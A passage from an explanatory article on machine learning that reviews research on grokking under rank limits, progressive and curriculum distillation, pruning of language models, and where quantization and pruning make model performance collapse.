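| Weights into neurons, 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 19,850 |
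| Weights into neurons, 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 22,500 |
| Token table, split, no limit | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 18,050 |
| Token table, 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 23,150 |
| Token table, 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 18,050 |
| Token table, 16 or 8 | 0 of 10 | none | 25,000 |

When failed runs are counted, no limit beats its full-rank control, and most do worse. Some limits look helpful only because the averages leave out failed runs. The tightest limit on the weights into the neurons has the lowest average of any split matrix, but four of its five runs failed. Five seeds are too few to rank the milder limits with confidence.

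The finished solution used only about 13 directions in the weights into the neurons and eight in the token table. Limits of 16 or more directions were therefore large enough for this solution, but most of them still made grokking later or less reliable. The extra directions seem to help training find a solution that doesn't need them, and spare heads and neurons can help in the same way.

The choice of control matters even more in the network without attention. Splitting its first weight matrix without limiting the rank brought grokking forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667. Limiting the rank to 64 delayed grokking to step 2,450, and a limit of 32 delayed it to step 4,133. Limits of 16 or less prevented it for at least 100,000 steps. The limit of 32 therefore seems to make grokking three times faster when the control is the ordinary network, but about 2.5 times slower when the control is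 the split network with no rank limit.

The order of events also suggests that low rank follows grokking. Every transformer that grokked had memorised its training sums by step 250, but they reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In both early and late cases, the effective rank of the weights into the neurons fell most steeply about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%.

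A gentler method gave a similar result. Mehendale and Chopra added a penalty on the combined strength of all the directions in the first weight matrix of the network without attention. This lowered the effective rank well before grokking but delayed grokking from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty three times as strong stopped the network from learning at all. For low-rank problems, *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* recommends using the weakest such penalty that still works and training far past the point of overfitting.

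## How distillation and pruning bring abilities to smaller models

A small network can gain an ability much sooner if a larger network has already done the slow part of the learning. Distillation trains the small network on the larger network's outputs, while pruning makes the larger network smaller by removing some of its weights and keeping the rest.

### What a half-trained teacher adds

Ordinary distillation uses only the finished teacher. In progressive distillation, the student learns from checkpoints saved during the teacher's training, in order from earlier to later. Panigrahi and colleagues studied why this helps, using a sparse parity problem in which only six of 100 inputs determine the answer. Their teacher had 50,000 neurons and their student had 100.

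The hard part of this problem is finding the six switches. A finished teacher is little help with the search because its answers match the correct answers already in the data. A half-trained teacher still makes mistakes, and those mistakes depend on the switches it has begun to use.

In this invented example, the lamp is lit if exactly one of the two relevant switches, A and B, is on. The table gives the share of examples in which each teacher answers "lit".

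| A | B | Finished teacher | Half-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0% | 10% |
| On | Off | 100% | 70% |
| Off | On | 100% | 70% |
| On | On | 0% | 50% |

The finished teacher answers "lit" half the time whether A is on or off. The half-trained teacher answers "lit" 60% of the time when A is on and 40% when it is off, so a student can identify A without knowing anything about B. If the teacher's mistakes don't depend on the other switches, it answers "lit" equally often whether each of those is on or off.

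Panigrahi and colleagues found this pattern in their real teacher. During its phase change, its outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six relevant switches than with the other 94, and these correlations faded as training went on. The researchers had also sharpened the teacher's outputs until they were close to yes-or-no answers, so the student benefited mainly from which answers the teacher got wrong and did not need finely graded probabilities.

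### How much sooner the student learns

The teacher trained for 20 million steps, with one new example per step. Its phase change lasted from about step 9.7 million to about step 10.8 million. Panigrahi and colleagues took checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of this period. They trained a student on each one for a million steps and then switched it to the finished teacher. Only the student that started with the middle checkpoint, from step 10.2 million, reached 100% accuracy. The checkpoint from the end of the phase change was a worse starting point, even though it was more accurate than the middle one.

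In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction*, Gupta and Karmalkar (2025) repeated the comparison with networks of the same widths. Their progressively distilled student switched to the finished teacher after 500,000 steps and had learned the task by about one million steps. A student trained only with the finished teacher had made no significant progress after two million.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved that the gap grows with the size of the problem. Suppose k of d switches control the lamp. With one well-chosen intermediate checkpoint, the number of examples the student needs grows roughly as 2^k × d². Learning from the data alone takes at least about d^(k−1) examples, and a nearly perfect teacher doesn't remove this lower bound. For d = 100 and k = 6, the two expressions give 640,000 and 10 billion. These figures show how the difficulty scales rather than predict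 actual example counts, because they leave out constants, logarithms and the accuracy required, and the proof assumes large batches. Doubling d multiplies the first expression by four and the second by 32.

The student needed about a tenth as many steps as the teacher, but each teacher step takes about 500 times as much arithmetic. Training the teacher up to step 10.2 million therefore uses roughly 5,100 times as much computation as a million steps of the student. The teacher must also process every example that the student learns from. If producing an answer takes a third of the arithmetic of a teacher training step, the answers alone use about 170 times as much computation as the student's training. Progressive distillation makes sense here only if someone already has the teacher and its checkpoints, or specifically wants a small network, for example because it takes less computation to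 run.

The method also worked on sparse parity in transformers, using a teacher with 32 attention heads and a student with four. Adding heads sped up learning more than enlarging each head or widening the blocks of neurons did, which fits the idea of a parallel search. The student gets the result of that search from the teacher without needing the extra heads to carry it out.

### From switches to sentences

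Panigrahi and colleagues then studied language, using BERT-type transformers, which learn by filling in hidden words. They generated an artificial language from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds each sentence as a branching tree. The teacher had 32 attention heads per layer and the student had eight.

The teacher's loss hardly changed for the first 5% of training, fell rapidly over roughly the next 20%, and then declined slowly. The best single intermediate checkpoint again came from the middle of the rapid fall, at step 1,000. To test what the teacher had learned by then, the researchers compared its predictions for a hidden word with and without the neighbouring words visible. In "The cat ran away", for example, they might hide only "cat", or hide "The" and "ran" as well. The teacher depended most on the immediate neighbours at step 1,000, and later relied more on distant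 words.

The early checkpoint therefore seems to help with grammar as the half-trained teacher helped with parity, by offering a simpler pattern to learn first. Students trained this way learned faster and made better use of distant words than students that used only the finished teacher or only the data. The researchers had to search for a good schedule, and in the test of single checkpoints they tried 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps on the early checkpoint.

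A similar pattern appeared with text from Wikipedia and books. The teacher had 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, and the student had four per layer. Progressive distillation made the student more accurate at predicting hidden words. This accuracy is an average over many kinds of words, so it doesn't show when any particular ability appeared. Only the parity experiments show a student going through a phase change sooner.

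### A curriculum from the finished teacher

Progressive distillation is impossible if nobody kept the checkpoints, and developers often publish only the final version of a model. Gupta and Karmalkar showed that a finished teacher can still supply easier lessons, because its early layers contain simpler patterns than its output does. Their method has three steps:

1. Take an early layer of the teacher and mix its activity at random into as many numbers as the student's corresponding layer has.
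2. Train the student, up to that layer, to reproduce those numbers. Repeat this for later layers.
3. Train the whole student on the teacher's final outputs.

In sparse parity, the teacher's first layer gives large weights to the six relevant switches and small weights to the rest. This difference survives when 50,000 neurons are randomly mixed into 100 numbers, because random sums of large contributions tend to be larger in magnitude than random sums of small ones. In the proof, the typical correlation with a relevant switch is at least d times as strong as with an irrelevant one, and d is 100 in this problem.

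The student trained on the first layer for 500,000 steps and then on the final outputs. Its accuracy barely improved during the first stage because the part that produces the answer had not yet been trained, so a plot of accuracy alone would make this stage look like a plateau. Accuracy then rose rapidly, and by one million steps the student was almost as accurate as the progressively distilled one.

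On the artificial grammar, the order of training mattered. Gupta and Karmalkar trained two students for 6,000 steps each, including 2,700 steps on the teacher's internal layers. The student that copied three layers in turn did better than ordinary distillation, while the one that copied a single layer did worse. The three-layer student's advantage therefore doesn't come just from learning from the teacher's internal layers.

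They also compared the methods by how much computation they used. The new method's early steps need less computation because they train only some of the layers, but ordinary distillation was still ahead at first. The new method overtook it after about 8 × 10¹² FLOPs. Both methods need the same trained teacher, so the computation used to train it doesn't affect this comparison, though it would count in a comparison with a student that learns from the data alone. On Wikipedia text, the new method was more accurate than ordinary distillation after 24,000 steps, the first 7,500 of which trained internal layers.

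### Easier tasks in the data

Training data can also include easier tasks to learn from. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) combined four small parity problems into a large one. Each small problem depended on a different four of 64 bits, and the large one depended on all 16. Extra input bits indicated which problem to solve.

Of 40 networks the researchers trained on all five problems, 27 learned the large one within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the large problem alone learned it within two billion. Only one in five examples in the mixed data came from the large problem, so the successful networks also saw far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

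Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the large problem more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. The task is contrived, as the researchers acknowledge, and many real specialised networks learn well from specialised data. But where skills build on each other in this way, a broadly trained network may acquire a narrow ability that a small specialist network would rarely learn. Compressing the broad network would then be a way to produce a small network with that ability.

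### Pruned and retrained language models

In the experiments on winning tickets and grokked tickets, the researchers reset the weights left after pruning to their initial values. Developers who prune a language model usually keep the trained values instead and continue training to recover lost performance.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with training from scratch. They removed neurons and other components from Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and retrained the remaining network on Python code. They also trained models of various sizes from random weights, some on the code and others on the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. For a given number of parameters, the pruned models needed much less data to reach a given loss.

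They call this result tentative. They did not adjust the training settings to each model's size, so the models trained from random weights could probably have done better. The data count also starts after pruning, so it excludes the data Llama-3.2-1B was trained on before that. According to Meta, which released the model, Llama-3.2-1B was made by pruning an eight-billion-parameter model and training the result partly on the outputs of larger models. A full account of the training required would have to include those models as well.

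After moderate retraining, models that had lost random components did about as well as models that had lost the components judged least important for Python. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, by contrast, random subnetworks learned more slowly the smaller they were. The pruned language models' lead probably comes more from the trained values of their remaining weights than from a well-chosen pattern of connections.

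Michaud and colleagues used a measure closer to an emergence time, the number of training images a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy on even handwritten digits. They started from a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons that could already read all ten digits. Pruned versions of it needed fewer images than distilled networks or networks trained from scratch. Among networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, only those made by aggressive pruning reached the threshold consistently.

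*Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog* removes parts of a language model in small portions, with training in between. The 2026 paper compares the results with the original models and with other pruning methods. After further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same scores in mathematics as the original:

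| Test | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.7% | 84.9% |
| Minerva Math | 26.1% | 24.1% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 61.2% |

The difference on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500. These scores come from finished models, so they show that the ability survived but not when it appeared. The Python experiments record how much data each model needed, but they measure average loss, which can't show when a particular programming skill appeared.

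### The parent's share of the cost

An invented example shows how much depends on the parent. Suppose a company trains a model with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens, prunes it to one billion parameters and retrains it on 50 billion tokens. A one-billion-parameter model that starts from random weights needs a trillion tokens to match it. If computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, the costs are:

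| Training run | Billions of parameters × billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Parent | 8,000 |
| Retraining after pruning | 50 |
| Small model from scratch | 1,000 |

The pruned model takes a twentieth as many units if the parent isn't counted, and about eight times as many if it is. The company would have to make nine such models from the same parent before pruning took fewer units overall. In practice it may want the parent anyway, in which case only the 50 units are extra. Busbridge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about distillation.

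### Where compression destroys an ability

A model can usually lose some of its weights or precision without much harm, but further compression can make it fail abruptly. Berti and colleagues describe a benchmark of about 40 compression methods on LLaMA-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models, published in 2026 as *Phase transitions in large language model compression*. Gupta (2026), in *Capability-Guided Compression*, gives a second account of it, which differs on one of the thresholds:

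| Method | Where performance collapses |
|---|---|
| Removing individual weights | 55–65% removed |
| Removing whole heads, neurons or layers | 30–45% removed |
| Lowering the precision of the weights | Around or below 3 bits per weight |
| Replacing matrices with low-rank versions | 20–30% reduction (Berti and colleagues) or 16–40%, depending on the method (Gupta) |

Lowering precision saves the most memory before the collapse. Going from 16 bits per weight to three saves 81%, whereas removing 60% of the weights saves at most 60%. *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs* (2025) also found a critical point around three bits. At equal compression, models stored in four bits did better than models with three quarters of their weights removed.

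According to the benchmark, each of the three kinds of threshold comes from a different kind of redundancy. Pruning uses up spare parts, quantization uses up unneeded precision, and low-rank methods use up overlap between directions in a matrix. If the errors simply add up, a developer can combine methods without moving the threshold of any of them. For example, removing half the weights and storing the rest in three bits would leave about 9% of the original size, and neither step would pass its threshold. According to Berti and colleagues, the benchmark's combined strategy reduced a model to about 10% of its size with almost no loss.

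*Break Through the Compression Bottleneck* (2026) disputes part of this. It offers a proof that low-rank methods and quantization are not independent, and its experiments show significant losses when the two are combined without a correction. A threshold measured for one method may therefore allow too much compression in a model already compressed by another.

How sharp a collapse looks also depends on how researchers measure it. A common measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If compression raises the loss steadily from 2 to 3, 4 and 5, perplexity goes from about 7 to 20, 55 and 148, and the curve seems to rise suddenly. Perplexity can also miss damage. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of Llama 2 7B, retrained for other languages, that had almost the same perplexity in the target language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice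 tests. Gupta recommends always adding at least one test of reasoning.

Some failures are obvious under any measure. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) pruned models that write out their reasoning before answering, and found that their performance collapsed on every test at certain levels of pruning. With 70% or 80% of its weights removed, a 32-billion-parameter model repeated one or a few sentences until it reached the length limit.

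### Large models tolerate more compression

In the benchmark, larger models could be compressed further before collapsing. At two bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model kept about 90% of its accuracy on MMLU, while models with fewer than ten billion parameters lost at least a quarter of theirs. At that precision, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, about as much as a nine-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Compression can therefore fit the abilities of a very large model into the memory that a much smaller one would normally need.

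Two bits are not always enough, even for a large model. Berti and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in which four-bit quantization preserved most emergent abilities but two-bit quantization often reduced accuracy almost to guessing. The difference may come from the quantization method, in which case the threshold would depend on the method as well as the model. Further training after quantization restored much of the lost performance.

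The most direct comparison between a compressed large model and a small one uses ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. A compressed LLaMA-2-7B scored 55.0, while LLaMA-3.2-1B, which uses a similar amount of memory, scored 45.0. Berti and colleagues describe LLaMA-3.2-1B as natively trained and suggest that compression preserves features that a small model never acquires.

That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. If Meta's account is right, LLaMA-3.2-1B also benefited from progress in larger models, so the comparison is between two ways of transferring that progress. The two models also come from different generations and learned from different data. Matching them by memory favours the compressed model if the small one is still stored in 16 bits. Quantizing the small model to four bits would make it a quarter of the size, probably with a modest loss of accuracy.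 A better test would be to train a small and a large model on the same data, compress both, and compare them over a range of sizes and tasks.

### Keeping an ability and acquiring it

A distilled student or a grokked ticket has to learn an ability in a new training run, but a pruned language model starts with most of what its parent had learned. If the pruned model's score falls after pruning and soon recovers, it may have kept the ability throughout.

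Michaud and colleagues found a way to tell whether a small pruned network had kept an ability or relearned it. They pruned a network that had learned combined parity problems, then trained it for another 1,000 steps on one of the combined problems alone. A network can't learn such a problem from scratch in that time, so any network that regained its accuracy must have kept part of the solution. The same control would work for language models. A researcher could give the pruned model new random weights and train it for equally long. If it failed to learn the task, the quick recovery of the original pruned model would mean that it had kept part of the ability.

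The researchers also tried to preserve a network's ability to solve one combined problem while erasing its ability to solve another. Even after the heaviest pruning that still let the first ability recover, some networks could partly relearn the second. Both abilities were spread over many of the same neurons. An ability can therefore remain in a compressed model after it stops showing up in tests, so a sudden improvement during retraining is weak evidence that the model has just acquired it.

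The limits on keeping and acquiring an ability can also differ. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They switched off a random share of the neurons during training and, independently, another share during testing. With 70% of the neurons off during testing, the result depended on the training:

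- If training had switched off less than about 25% of the neurons, the network had learned the task but failed the test. More training images made its test loss worse.
- If training had switched off between about 25% and 70%, the network still worked, and more images helped.
- If training had switched off more than about 70%, the network never learned the task properly, however many images it had.

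Whether 30% of the neurons were enough therefore depended on how the network had been trained. Pan and colleagues switched off a new selection of neurons each time, whereas pruning removes them permanently, and their networks had no more than five hidden layers. Even so, the results give reason not to treat a compression threshold as the smallest size at which a network could learn the task. An ordinarily trained network may lose an ability at a size where a network trained from the start to work with missing parts can acquire it.
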